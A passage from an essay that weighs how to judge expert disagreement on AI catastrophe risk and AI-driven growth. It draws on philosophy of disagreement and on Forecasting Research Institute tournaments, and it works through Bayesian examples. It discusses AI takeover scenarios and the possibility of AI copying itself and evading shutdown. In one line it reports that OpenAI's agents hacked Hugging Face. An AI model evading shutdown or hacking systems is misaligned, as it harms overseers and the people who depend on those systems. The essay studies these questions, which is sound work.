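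Cunningham's reading fits the most famous numbers well. Acemoglu's 0.07 points is an estimate for AI close to today's, while Amodei's 10 to 15% is for something far more capable, so the two hardly contradict each other. Acemoglu answered "Huge uncertainty" in the Clark Center's *AI and Growth* poll of economists, and he wrote that future capabilities could be much better than now. Anthropic's economic scenarios, which all use the same economic model, also show how much the results depend on the AI assumed. According to Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?*, AI makes the American economy 1.6% bigger in 2030 if its effects resemble the internet's, 8.3% bigger if it can do half of all knowledge work, and 32.4% bigger if it does nearly all of it. But the last case also assumes that businesses adopt AI very quickly, which is a claim about economics.

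Karger and colleagues' figure of 0.3% mostly reflects economists' belief that even very capable AI would change growth only a little. It doesn't show that they agree about the future of AI, because disagreement about which scenario will happen can change growth forecasts only if the scenarios lead to different growth. The middle half of economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of between 7 and 20%. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, that 13-point difference in probability changes the overall forecast by only about 0.13 points. If rapid progress adds 20 points, as some technologists believe, the same difference changes the forecast by 2.6 points.

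Economists and technologists really disagree about that belief, and persuading economists that AI will advance quickly wouldn't settle the disagreement. Karger and colleagues may already have partly tested this by comparing their results with those of a separate panel surveyed in February 2026. The panel's members thought rapid progress more likely, but their economic forecasts were almost the same.

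## When is it reasonable to dismiss an expert on the other side?

Nobody has time to check every argument about AI, so everyone in this dispute sometimes has to decide whom to believe. An official who can't follow a growth model or an alignment paper has to choose between experts, and the experts have to decide which opponents deserve an answer.

### How a layperson can choose between experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use when two experts disagree:

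1. the arguments they give for their own views and against each other's
2. how many other experts agree with each of them
3. what other experts think of their competence, including their credentials
4. their interests and biases
5. their records on earlier questions

A layperson usually can't check an expert's premises but can watch how the experts argue. If one expert rebuts everything the other says and never gets a rebuttal in return, she probably knows more about the subject. Goldman puts less trust in speed and polish, since a skilled debater can seem better informed than he is.

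Having more experts on one side doesn't always mean there is more evidence for it. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Even a thousand followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion, however reliable he is. The same is true of people who copy him only sometimes, if they are equally likely to agree with him when he is right and when he is wrong.

Suppose an expert is three times as likely to believe a claim if it is true as if it is false. Her opinion has a likelihood ratio of 3, and someone who gave the claim a probability of 10% should raise that to 25%. A second expert then agrees with her. If he would have agreed 80% of the time whether she was right or wrong, their combined ratio stays at 3. If he would have agreed 80% of the time when she was right but only 40% when she was wrong, the ratio doubles to 6, and the probability rises to 40%.

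Both sides appeal to numbers without making this adjustment. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, cites a broad consensus in the AI safety community and open letters with thousands of signatures. But people often join that community because they already think the risk is serious, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests. Critics who cite unworried AI researchers have a similar problem, since most of the experts in Field's survey had either never heard of instrumental convergence or only heard of it.

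Goldman thinks track records may be a layperson's best evidence about which experts to trust. Most people can't work out today whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether it happens. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must know something. Nobody can build up a record of predicting human extinction. Forecasters on both sides have records on short-term questions, but those are only indirect evidence of how well they can predict a catastrophe.

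### When equally good experts disagree

Experts have opinions of their own, so they face a different problem. Suppose two friends work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. They have been right equally often in the past, and neither is unusually tired or has drunk more. In *Epistemology of Disagreement*, the philosopher David Christensen (2007) thinks each friend should become less confident and treat the two answers as about equally likely to be right.

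Christensen bases this on a rule that he should assess the possible explanations for a disagreement "in a way that's independent of my reasoning on the matter under dispute" (The Swarthmore Phoenix, *Philosopher Urges Epistemological Conciliation*, 2007). The friend who got $43 therefore can't argue that the other friend must have made a mistake because the answer is $43, but she could point out that he has had four glasses of wine.

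Adam Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends a similar position, which he calls the equal weight view. Suppose you and a friend judge horse races by eye, and you think she is as good at it as you are. If you could be 70% confident of being right each time you disagreed, then after 100 disagreements you could conclude, without checking any results, that you had been right in about 70 of them and were the better judge. Elga finds this absurd, so he thinks you should have been 50% confident each time. The figure changes if you know something relevant about the circumstances, for example that your friend can't think straight in hot weather and that the day was hot.

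Thomas Kelly, another philosopher, objects that this throws away evidence. Suppose the evidence supports a 20% probability for a claim. One person weighs it correctly and arrives at 20%, while an equally qualified person makes a mistake and arrives at 80%. If they split the difference, both end up at 50%, and what the evidence supported no longer matters. Kelly thinks the person who reasoned well has good reason to stay closer to 20%.

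Kelly is right that a blunder doesn't become good evidence because a clever person made it. But his view is hard to act on, because the person at 80% also believes he weighed the evidence correctly. Kelly's view is more useful to a third person who can examine both lines of reasoning. Elga acknowledges that his own view has a drawback too, which is that people with many well-informed opponents might have to give up nearly all their convictions on controversial subjects, unless they can show that most of those opponents aren't their equals.

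Suppose a risk researcher puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%, a critic puts it at 1%, and they regard each other as equals. Averaging their probabilities gives 10.5%, while taking the geometric mean of their odds gives about 4.8%. The equal weight view doesn't specify which method to use, but either would require at least one of them to change their estimate much more than people in this dispute usually do.

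In another of Christensen's cases, which is closer to the AI dispute, two doctors have the same evidence about a very sick patient. One cares more about how simple a diagnosis is and the other about how well it fits the data, so one is 65% confident in a diagnosis and the other is 35% confident. Christensen thinks the more confident doctor can't prescribe the excruciating treatment for it while saying that her colleague's way of weighing the evidence is just as reasonable. She has to explain what is wrong with that approach or move toward her colleague's view. Economists likewise give more weight to the history of technology, and risk researchers to reasoning about how a very capable agent would behave. Neither group can defend recommending an expensive policy by saying that people weigh these things differently.

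### Who is the expert on AI catastrophe?

To decide whether an opponent is your equal, you need to know what kind of knowledge the question requires. Nathan Ballantyne's *Epistemic Trespassing* (2018) is about experts who make confident judgments outside their own field. For example, Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry, later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Ballantyne defines an expert as someone who has enough of a field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it. He calls a question "hybridized" if answering it takes evidence or skills from more than one field.

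Whether AI will cause a catastrophe is a question of this kind. Machine-learning researchers know most about what today's systems can do and how training shapes them. Economists know how companies adopt new technology, security experts know how intruders get past monitoring, and political scientists know how governments have handled dangerous weapons. Carlsmith's premises draw on all of these fields. A machine-learning researcher who is sure that companies will keep their systems under control may be trespassing, and so may a risk researcher who is sure how fast AI will transform the economy.

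Goldman calls someone an expert in the strong sense if they know many of the true answers to a field's main questions, and in the weak sense if they know the evidence, the arguments, and what the leading researchers think of them. Many risk researchers are experts on AI catastrophe in the weak sense, but nobody has yet been able to prove expertise in the strong sense. Their knowledge of the field is a good reason to trust their account of the arguments, and a weaker reason to trust their conclusions.

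Ballantyne considers three defenses of trespassing and thinks they rarely succeed. All of them are tempting in the AI dispute:

- The other field has no relevant evidence. A risk researcher might say this about economic history, and a critic might say it about AI safety research. Ballantyne accepts this defense against astrology, but he warns that it is much easier to call a field worthless than to know that it is.
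- My own field settles the question. An economist might say that a century of steady growth rules out an explosion. If the evidence were that strong, it would be hard to explain why informed people are still arguing.
- My skills carry over. Studies of learning suggest that skills often fail to transfer to unfamiliar subjects, or that people apply them where they don't fit. When researchers told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three quarters answered with a number.

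Ballantyne wants experts who make judgments outside their field to learn the other field, work with someone who knows it, or become less confident. They can also make a conditional claim. For example, the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey could forecast growth under rapid AI progress without having to know how likely that progress was.

In Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, the economist Noah Smith asks who decides which experts own which territory, and complains that Ballantyne ignores the benefits of trespassing. The AI dispute gives Smith some support. Titotal, who found the errors in the AI 2027 model, is a physicist, and the people who started AI safety research couldn't have trained in a field that didn't yet exist. But Ballantyne objects to outsiders being confident of the answer, not to their investigating the question, and titotal mostly argued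 for less confidence.

### Explaining a belief without refuting it

Yampolskiy sorts skeptics into six groups:

- non-experts
- "wrong experts", meaning AI researchers who don't study safety
- professional skeptics, such as members of skeptics' organizations
- people who don't know the literature
- people who have rejected only weak versions of the argument
- people with a conflict of interest or some other bias

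Each of these can be a reason to give someone's opinion less weight. Yampolskiy also calls skeptics smart and ethical, and he answers many of their arguments. But his list leaves out well-informed people who have considered the best arguments and still aren't convinced. Thorstad, for example, knows the literature on power-seeking well and criticizes it in detail.

Yampolskiy compares an AI researcher who judges safety to a cement expert who decides where a building's emergency exits should go. The comparison makes AI researchers seem less qualified to judge safety than they are. Fire-safety engineers have studied many real fires, but AI safety researchers have never studied a superintelligent system. Other AI researchers also know much of what safety researchers know about today's systems.

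In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) go further and classify skeptical arguments by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", so readers learn that the skeptics are mistaken before learning why. To their credit, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy say they can't judge in good faith whether a skeptic has a hidden motive.

Showing that someone is ignorant or biased helps explain how they could have come to believe something false, but it doesn't show that the belief is false. Treating it as a refutation is a mistake that philosophers call the genetic fallacy. Even if an economist learned to doubt explosive growth from a poor textbook, growth could still stay at 2%.

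Steven Byrnes, the safety researcher who analyzed the Munk debate, argues that economics training makes people worse at thinking about future AI. Economists divide the inputs to production into labor and capital, and learn to expect that more capital will make workers more productive. An AI that could do any job would be both capital and labor, so Byrnes thinks these categories mislead people.

This is a better explanation than most, because it names an assumption that anyone can look for in an economist's work. But some economists who expect modest growth don't make that assumption, including Jones and Tonetti, and Moll and Imas. When a reader defended economists, Byrnes said he might have been too sarcastic, and that many computer scientists and neuroscientists are deeply mistaken about AGI too. If he is right about them, economics training can't be the main cause of the mistake.

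Byrnes made a stronger point in the same exchange. The reader thought the real disagreement was about whether superintelligence will arrive in the next decade or so. Byrnes answered that people routinely discuss the climate in 2050 or 2100. He thinks anyone who really expected superintelligence within 50 years would treat it as enormously important, so he doubts that most skeptical academics expect it even within that time. Critics can answer this by saying when they expect superintelligence, if ever.

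Critics' explanations for the fear of AI are often cruder. Yampolskiy collected dozens of their labels, including "crypto-religious", "technopanic" and "Terminator-like fantasies". The comparison with religion does raise the question of whether risk researchers are like the followers of Goldman's guru. The researchers share many arguments and often read the same forum, but they disagree about how large the risk is, and even about how to estimate it, more widely than mere followers would. The same question applies to economists who repeat Acemoglu's estimate without examining his inputs.

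A writer at the technology newsletter Big Technology uses the label "science fiction" more carefully. The writer says that employees of AI companies who put the risk of extinction at 10% or more are guessing, and that the percentage only makes the guess look like mathematics. That is true of all such estimates, including very low ones. The writer also thinks it unwise to dismiss the fears completely, especially after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

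### When a motive is evidence

The charge that warnings about AI are marketing can be more than name-calling, because a motive can affect how much we learn from what someone says. Suppose you give a 10% probability to the claim that a company's next AI model is dangerous, and then someone at the company says that it is. How far you should move depends on how likely that person was to say so if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false. The numbers in this table are invented:

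| Who gives the warning | Chance of a warning if the model is dangerous | Chance if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | Your 10% becomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An executive who thinks warnings attract investors | 80% | 80% | 1 | 10% |
| An executive who also worries about being wrong in public | 80% | 60% | 1.3 | 13% |
| An engineer who will lose her job and shares | 30% | 3% | 10 | 53% |

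We learn nothing about the danger from the first executive's warning, because we would have heard it whether or not the danger was real. If someone proves that a warning is pure marketing, we should go back to the probability we gave the danger before we heard it, but no lower. The engineer's warning is much more informative, even though she is less likely than the executive to speak up when the danger is real.

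The engineer's sacrifice is good evidence that she is sincere, but sincere people make mistakes. If engineers have, say, a 30% chance of becoming convinced of a danger when it is real and a 20% chance when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 1.5. Your estimate of the danger then rises from 10% to only 14%, however many shares she gave up.

The other limit is that large companies have many employees. If 2,000 people work on a safe model and each independently has a 0.1% chance of resigning in alarm, there is an 86% chance that at least one will. So one resignation is weak evidence, and we should also ask what the other employees think. The BBC spoke to several current or former employees of companies such as OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind who doubt the warnings of mass death, according to Mesazhi, an Albanian news site that carried its reporting. Some of them laughed. Colin Fraser, a data scientist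 at Meta, said there is no real evidence that AI models will inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths. He may be right, although Carlsmith's argument doesn't require this outcome to be inevitable.

The marketing charge depends on whether the warnings help the companies. The Big Technology writer thinks they do more harm than good, because politicians have responded by calling for hearings and pauses just when the companies need to grow fast to prepare to go public, which makes marketing a poor explanation. The writer also points out that employees who speak out can gain podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at lobby groups, so they may be giving up less than it seems.

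Motives can distort both sides' claims. Yampolskiy compares AI companies to tobacco companies, which told the public for years that cigarettes were safe, and expects people in the AI industry to play down dangers that might lead to regulation. Critics say AI companies exaggerate the dangers to sell their products. Either could be true of a particular company. But someone who attributes every reassurance to fear of regulation and every warning to marketing can dismiss anything a company says, and so learns nothing from it. Risk researchers also have a motive to exaggerate, since their funding depends on people believing in the danger. Goldman warns that a whole research community may overstate its evidence to attract money.

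He also cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This suggests that we learn little when a company's study doesn't reach an unfavorable conclusion, because 95% of them don't, and that we should take it seriously when one does. It doesn't prove that any particular company study was wrong.

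People also use motives to dismiss growth forecasts. The investor and filmmaker Charles Ferguson (2026), in *Those Who Most Need to Understand AI Don't Get It*, thinks technologists who expect universal abundance are partly motivated by the money they stand to make, but also sincere. He remembers believing, as an internet startup founder in the 1990s, that the web would create an egalitarian paradise. An AI executive who is raising money would probably predict rapid growth whether or not it was coming, so the prediction alone is weak evidence (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). But Besiroglu argues that AI workers could multiply faster than people, and anyone can examine that argument without knowing who benefits.

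Ferguson is harder on economists. He cites their support for financial deregulation before the 2008 crisis and the money that banks paid some of them. This is a reason to distrust those economists about banks, but a much weaker reason to distrust economists' forecasts for AI. Nobody has shown that the economists who expect modest growth are paid to say so, and AI companies would presumably rather hear the opposite. Ferguson discloses that he has invested in Nvidia, six AI venture funds and many AI startups. By his own standard, readers should be cautious when he says that AI will change everything fast.

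### Conditions for discounting an expert

It seems reasonable to give an expert's opinion less weight when these conditions hold:

1. Your reason doesn't depend on the disputed conclusion. "He hasn't read the research on power-seeking" can be a good reason. "He thinks the risk is 1%, so he can't understand it" is not.
2. Your reason applies to this particular claim. LeCun's knowledge of neural networks counts for a lot on whether language models can reach human-level intelligence, and for much less on whether governments would shut down a dangerous system in time.
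3. You would apply it to someone on your own side. A risk researcher who ignores economists because they don't know machine learning should also ignore philosophers who don't.
4. If your reason is a motive, you think the expert would have been about as likely to say the same thing if it were false.
5. You discount only the person's word. If they also give an argument that you can check, you still have to answer it or find someone who can.

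Even then, the expert's opinion usually deserves some weight. Someone who meets the first four conditions might cut a likelihood ratio from 3 to 1.5, but would need a very strong reason to cut it to 1, which would give the opinion no weight.

People who dismiss experts too readily lose the critics most likely to notice their mistakes. They also make their own side look more unanimous than it is, because excluding doubters as "wrong experts" leaves only people who agree.

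Dismissing experts can have a large effect on a person's estimate. Suppose a risk researcher who puts the risk at 20% hears from five skeptical experts, and each opinion on its own has a likelihood ratio of 0.7. If the five reached their views independently, the estimate should fall to about 4%. If four of them copied the fifth, it should fall to about 15%. A researcher who finds a reason to ignore each of them stays at 20%. A critic who starts at 1% and ignores five equally credible, independent experts who are worried makes the same mistake, since their opinions should have raised the estimate to about 6%.

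## What happened when the two sides were paid to argue carefully?

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has twice paid people who disagree about AI to study and answer each other's arguments, in a large tournament in 2022 and a smaller, more intensive project in 2023. Both times, the participants finished almost as far apart as they started. There are several possible reasons, and anyone who hopes to settle the dispute by debate needs to know which is right.

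### The 2022 tournament

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. They asked specialists and superforecasters to explain their probabilities for various threats to humanity, and gave them incentives to share their best arguments during the discussion (*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, 2025).

According to Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts took part. The count of 80 seems to include specialists of every kind, because *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) mentions graduate students with a background in synthetic biology and general existential-risk researchers alongside the AI researchers.

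Forecasts about 2100 are difficult to reward, and a correct prediction of human extinction can't be rewarded at all. The organizers instead rewarded people for explaining their reasoning clearly and for predicting what the other group would forecast. The second reward was meant to make participants listen to the other group and understand which arguments persuade it. This was a sensible approach, but a participant who had seen the other group's earlier forecasts could simply copy them.

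These are the median forecasts for the period up to 2100. A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period.

| Forecast | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 | 2.6 |
| World economy grows over 15% in some year (start) | 25% | 5% | 5 | 20 |
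| The same (end) | 25% | 2.5% | 10 | 22.5 |

Asterisk gives the last ratio as 12, but the rounded medians in the same article yield 10. Either way, the superforecasters moved away from the experts on growth. They halved their forecast after months of hearing the case for a higher one, perhaps because they found that case weaker than they expected. They may also have paid more attention to one another than to the experts.

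Although the two groups disagreed about extinction, they often agreed about the near future. For example, superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Math Olympiad in 2035, and experts in 2030. Some of the tournament's short-term forecasts can now be checked, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* notes that participants expected more progress in climate technology by 2024 than occurred.

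Several readers and participants blamed the tournament for the lack of persuasion. Scott Alexander doubted that a couple of months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, was enough for people who had never heard the arguments about AI extinction. Peter McCluskey, who took part, didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also admitted he arrived unprepared to explain why he thought AI was underhyped, because he had mostly forgotten that smart people disagreed. Damien Laird noticed that teams commented less as the months went on.

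### Eleven people on each side

Rosenberg and colleagues designed the 2023 project partly to find out whether these complaints were right. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents worked together to explain their disagreement. Twenty-two people took part during April and May. The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two specialists who had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew a lot about AI, and the organizers expected each of them to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. The organizers began their search for these participants with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

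The work was much more intensive than in the tournament. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these hour-long calls. They also started discussions on an online forum and stepped in a few times when people became combative. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

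Some of that difference comes from the skeptics' extra preparation. The organizers asked them to read *Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on how AI could transform the world, and most attended three question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk. The concerned group didn't get similar preparation on economic history or the reasons for doubt. So the project was a better test of whether skeptics change their minds after learning the case for danger than of whether concerned people change theirs after learning the case for doubt.

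At the end, participants listed the three best arguments for each side. Rosenberg and colleagues compared the lists and concluded that both groups could summarize the other's case well. They never directly asked participants whether the other group understood them, so Asterisk goes too far in describing the summaries as having satisfied the opposing side. Seven of the 11 skeptics and six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied with the other group in general, but some people complained of being misunderstood. The participants came close to passing the restatement test, but it isn't certain that they passed it.

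The skeptics seem to have done slightly better at it. Rosenberg and colleagues grouped the concerned participants' own arguments under six headings:

- Survival would require many things to go right.
- Past frequencies are a poor guide to a transformative technology.
- AI is progressing fast.
- Instrumental convergence is likely.
- Alignment is hard.
- Competition makes developers careless.

All but the first also appear in the skeptics' summary of the case for danger. The skeptics also had six arguments, but the concerned group's summary of them has only four headings: that extinction needs many steps, that killing everyone is hard, that the case for danger is mostly theoretical, and that people have controlled dangerous technologies before. It has no heading for the doubt that AI would want to harm people, although a few participants touched on it. It also leaves out the argument that 2100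 is too soon, which is a serious omission because timing turned out to be one of the biggest differences between the groups.

### How far they moved

These are the forecasts of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100:

| | Concerned | Skeptics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| Median at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Mean at the start | 28.4% | 0.54% |
| Mean at the end | 23.8% | 0.46% |
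| Range at the end | 2.4% to 55% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The gap between the medians fell from 24.9 points to 19.9, nearly all of it because the concerned group became less worried. The reasons people gave make this weaker evidence that the debate worked. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three credited the way governments and the public were responding to AI. GPT-4 had come out in March, and during the project many leading figures signed a public statement about the danger. One of the three went from 60% to 30% partly because of this response. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, one had moved some probability from extinction to AI takeover, and one gave no reason. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing mistake.

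The project had no comparison group of people who followed the news that spring without debating anyone, so even the small change in beliefs may have had little to do with the debate. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later published the study as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025) in the journal *Risk Analysis*, where it went through the kind of peer review that Tyler Cowen wants for claims about AI risk.

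The study used an unusually strict definition of existential catastrophe. It included only extinction or a collapse that kept humanity below a million people, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. If AI took permanent control and billions of people lived on, Carlsmith would call it an existential catastrophe, but it would not count under this study's definition. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary found the focus on extinction confusing for this reason, and thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as an extremely bad outcome.

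Changing the definition doesn't remove the disagreement, though. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, the skeptics' median was 1% and the other group's was 32%. The skeptics' figure is about eight times their final forecast for existential catastrophe, so some of their doubt was about whether AI could kill everyone.

### The search for cruxes

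The participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them events that might happen by 2030. They turned the most promising into 33 questions that participants answered in about ten minutes each, and spent about an hour on each of four questions. For every question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if the event happened.

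A good crux is an event that would change someone's estimate of the risk and is reasonably likely to happen. Suppose someone puts the risk at 20% and thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If that happens, she will raise her estimate to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. That was a strong crux by this project's standards. A shocking event that she gave a one-in-a-thousand chance would usually be a weak crux, because she would probably learn nothing from waiting for it.

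In the table, each cell gives the group's median probability for the event, followed by its median risk of existential catastrophe if the event happens:

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Skeptics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25%, then 25% | 1%, then 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20%, then 6% | 3%, then 0.10% |
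| The tournament's superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 5% or more | 30%, then 28% | 5%, then 1% |
| Major powers are at war for a year | 11.5%, then 40% | 2%, then 0.20% |
| Most people who have thought carefully about alignment accept a theoretical solution | 5%, then 2% | 5%, then 0.10% |
| American growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25%, then 25% | 10%, then 0.10% |

Of the questions that resolve by 2030, the first did the most to bring the two sides together. But Rosenberg and colleagues expect its answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 points to 21.5.

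Finding a much better crux would have been surprising. A forecaster's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates she expects to hold later, weighted by their probabilities. A skeptic at 0.12% therefore can't consistently give herself more than a 0.6% chance of ever reaching 20%. If an event were both likely to happen and likely to persuade her, she would already be more worried.

The skeptics most wanted to know about new lethal technologies and about AI that seeks power in practice, for instance by swinging an election on its own, while the concerned group cared more about progress on alignment. For both groups, the most informative question that resolves by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The skeptics would not have changed their forecasts at all if the alignment researchers had changed theirs, while the concerned group would have given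 some weight to a change among the superforecasters.

Rosenberg and colleagues prefer a kinder explanation for this than blind deference, like that of the followers in Goldman's guru example. If people whose judgment you trust have changed their minds by 2030, they probably learned something surprising. That is a fair way to learn from others, provided that the people you trust don't all rely on one another in the same way, because if every superforecaster waits for the others to change their minds, none of them will.

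Economic growth was a disappointing crux. Faster American growth by 2030 would not change the views of the typical member of either group, which supports the earlier point that growth and catastrophe are separate disputes. Whether there would be a year of 15% growth by 2070 was a more informative question, and for the concerned group it was the most informative of all. That group gave such a year a 43% chance, and the skeptics gave it 2%. But participants disagreed about what it would mean. One concerned participant said he would be less worried after such a year, because someone would almost certainly have built superintelligence by then and humanity would still be alive. One skeptic thought rapid growth might be a sign that AI was spreading faster than people could control it.

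These numbers are rough. The concerned group's median probability on the first question in the table was 25%, but it was 40% when the question appeared in slightly different words as a ten-minute question. With only 11 people in each group, Rosenberg and colleagues could not reliably tell most of the cruxes apart. They also didn't ask what people would think if several of the events happened together. Five surprises in the same direction could close much more of the gap than any one alone.

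### A thousand years instead of eighty

The two groups agreed much more closely about the distant future. The skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100. So these skeptics didn't doubt AI's abilities the way LeCun doubts those of language models.

Participants also estimated the chance that, over the next thousand years, AI would cause human extinction, halve the population, or push average well-being below 4 out of 10. The concerned group's median was 40% and the skeptics' was 30%, which is surprisingly high next to the skeptics' figure of 0.12%. It means that many skeptics see a substantial chance of AI going badly wrong, but later, or without ending humanity.

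The question changed the period and the list of bad outcomes at the same time, so it's hard to say which change matters more. If the skeptics spread their 30% evenly over the thousand years, they would give about a 2.7% chance to one of those outcomes before 2100, which is still more than 20 times their forecast for existential catastrophe. So either they expect most of the danger to fall short of existential catastrophe, or they expect most of it to come after this century.

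When asked in what year AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world, the concerned group gave a median answer of 2045 and the skeptics 2450. The wording may explain part of the gap. The commenter who objected to the focus on extinction also asked whether it would count as displacement if people chose to follow the advice of AI systems that served them well. But wording alone can't explain a difference of 405 years. The skeptics expected AI to surpass people at nearly all thinking by 2100, but to become the dominant force only three and a half centuries later. The Forecasting Research Institute says it would like to explain this delay. Some skeptics pointed to the physical abilities AI would need and to a long tail of tasks that would still require people, which is the economists' bottleneck argument in a different setting.

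The agreement matters more for policy than for science, since nobody can check a thousand-year forecast. Several skeptics found their own figures alarming. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity dies than to a 25% chance. People who think this way could support many of the same safeguards as someone who puts the risk at 20%, without settling whose number is right.

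### Would more time have helped?

In the 2023 results, the skeptics put in more than twice as many hours as the concerned group but changed their views less. Their median odds rose by a fifth, while the concerned group's fell by a quarter. This counts against the idea that people simply hadn't engaged enough. It isn't a clean test, because it compares different people, but it gives little reason to think that another 80 hours would have changed much.

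Participants also didn't follow the equal weight view. If the median members of the two groups had done so on the first day, they would both have ended up at about 12.6% by averaging their probabilities, or 1.8% by taking the geometric mean of their odds. People who stay at 25% and 0.1% after weeks of civil discussion must think they have some advantage over their opponents.

Opponents in other adversarial collaborations don't often change each other's minds either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in one and found that about 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and about 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group had learned when their own theory holds and when their opponent's does. Those scholars often had new experimental results to argue about, while the AI participants had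 only arguments, mostly about events that hadn't happened yet.

### Weak arguments and different starting points

The simpler explanation in the August 2026 Asterisk essay is that the arguments are weak. The magazine published the essay under its own name, but the writer is apparently Matt Clancy, since he says he took part in the magazine's 2023 debate on explosive growth and counts himself among the skeptics. He thinks people's views on AI come mostly from priors they formed over a lifetime of evidence that has almost nothing to do with AI. In his view, they are right not to move far from those priors when a new argument is weak.

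His example is the paper by Jones and Tonetti, in which growth explodes under some assumptions and continues as usual under others. A reader who expected either result could reasonably keep that view after reading it. The model would produce both results whether or not an explosion was coming, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

The writer admits that his explanation is partly circular. If a strong argument is by definition one that changes minds, then of course the arguments that failed were weak. It becomes more useful once we separate how far apart two people start from how much a piece of evidence should move them. The rule is

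odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The median concerned participant finished at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. The median skeptic finished at 0.12%, or about 1 to 832. Their odds therefore differ by a factor of 208. Suppose they both learn something that is ten times likelier if the danger is real than if it isn't, and they agree completely about that. The concerned participant's odds become 10 to 4, or about 71%, and the skeptic's become 10 to 832, or about 1.2%. The table gives the results for other evidence:

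| Likelihood ratio both accept | Concerned | Skeptic | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/10 | 2.4% | 0.012% | 2.4 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 |
| 10 | 71% | 1.2% | 70 |
| 100 | 96% | 10.7% | 85 |
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 54.6% | 45 |

So two people can agree on every piece of evidence and still see the gap between their estimates grow from 20 percentage points to 70. The gap would peak at 87 points if the likelihood ratio were about 58, even though their odds always differ by the same factor of 208. Onlookers would see one person become convinced of the danger and the other hardly react, and they would probably accuse the second of ignoring the evidence. They would be wrong, because the skeptic had raised her estimate tenfold.

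Reassuring evidence with a likelihood ratio of one tenth instead shrinks the gap to 2.4 points, because the concerned participant's estimate drops a lot while the skeptic's was already near zero. So shared evidence should bring the two sides together quickly if AI is safe, but if it is dangerous, their disagreement could grow for some time before it shrinks.

Different priors can explain why the two groups still disagreed, but not why people changed their estimates so little. If the debate had produced a strong argument for danger that everyone accepted, both groups would have become more worried. Instead, the concerned group's median went down slightly and the skeptics' went up. We would expect this if people had already taken their own side's arguments into account and found the other side's new but not very impressive. So Asterisk's explanation needs both the weak arguments and the distant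 priors.

The word "prior" can also make a belief sound more mysterious than it is. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the observation that a more intelligent species has often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. Alexander put the same two comparisons to Cowen. The two groups also disagreed about how much a multi-step theoretical argument should count. People can debate that question, and which comparison fits AI better, though such debates may be slow to persuade anyone.

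### Different beliefs about what causes what

The project's conditional forecasts suggest that the two sides interpret at least some evidence differently, unlike the two people in the arithmetic above. If METR found that AI could copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown, the median skeptic would go from 0.1% to 1%, which multiplies the odds by about ten. The median concerned participant would be at 25% if METR found this and at about 23% if it didn't, so the finding would barely change their odds. These figures combine medians from different people, so they are only a rough guide. But they suggest that the finding would surprise the skeptics much more than the concerned group, who already assumed such abilities were part of the danger.

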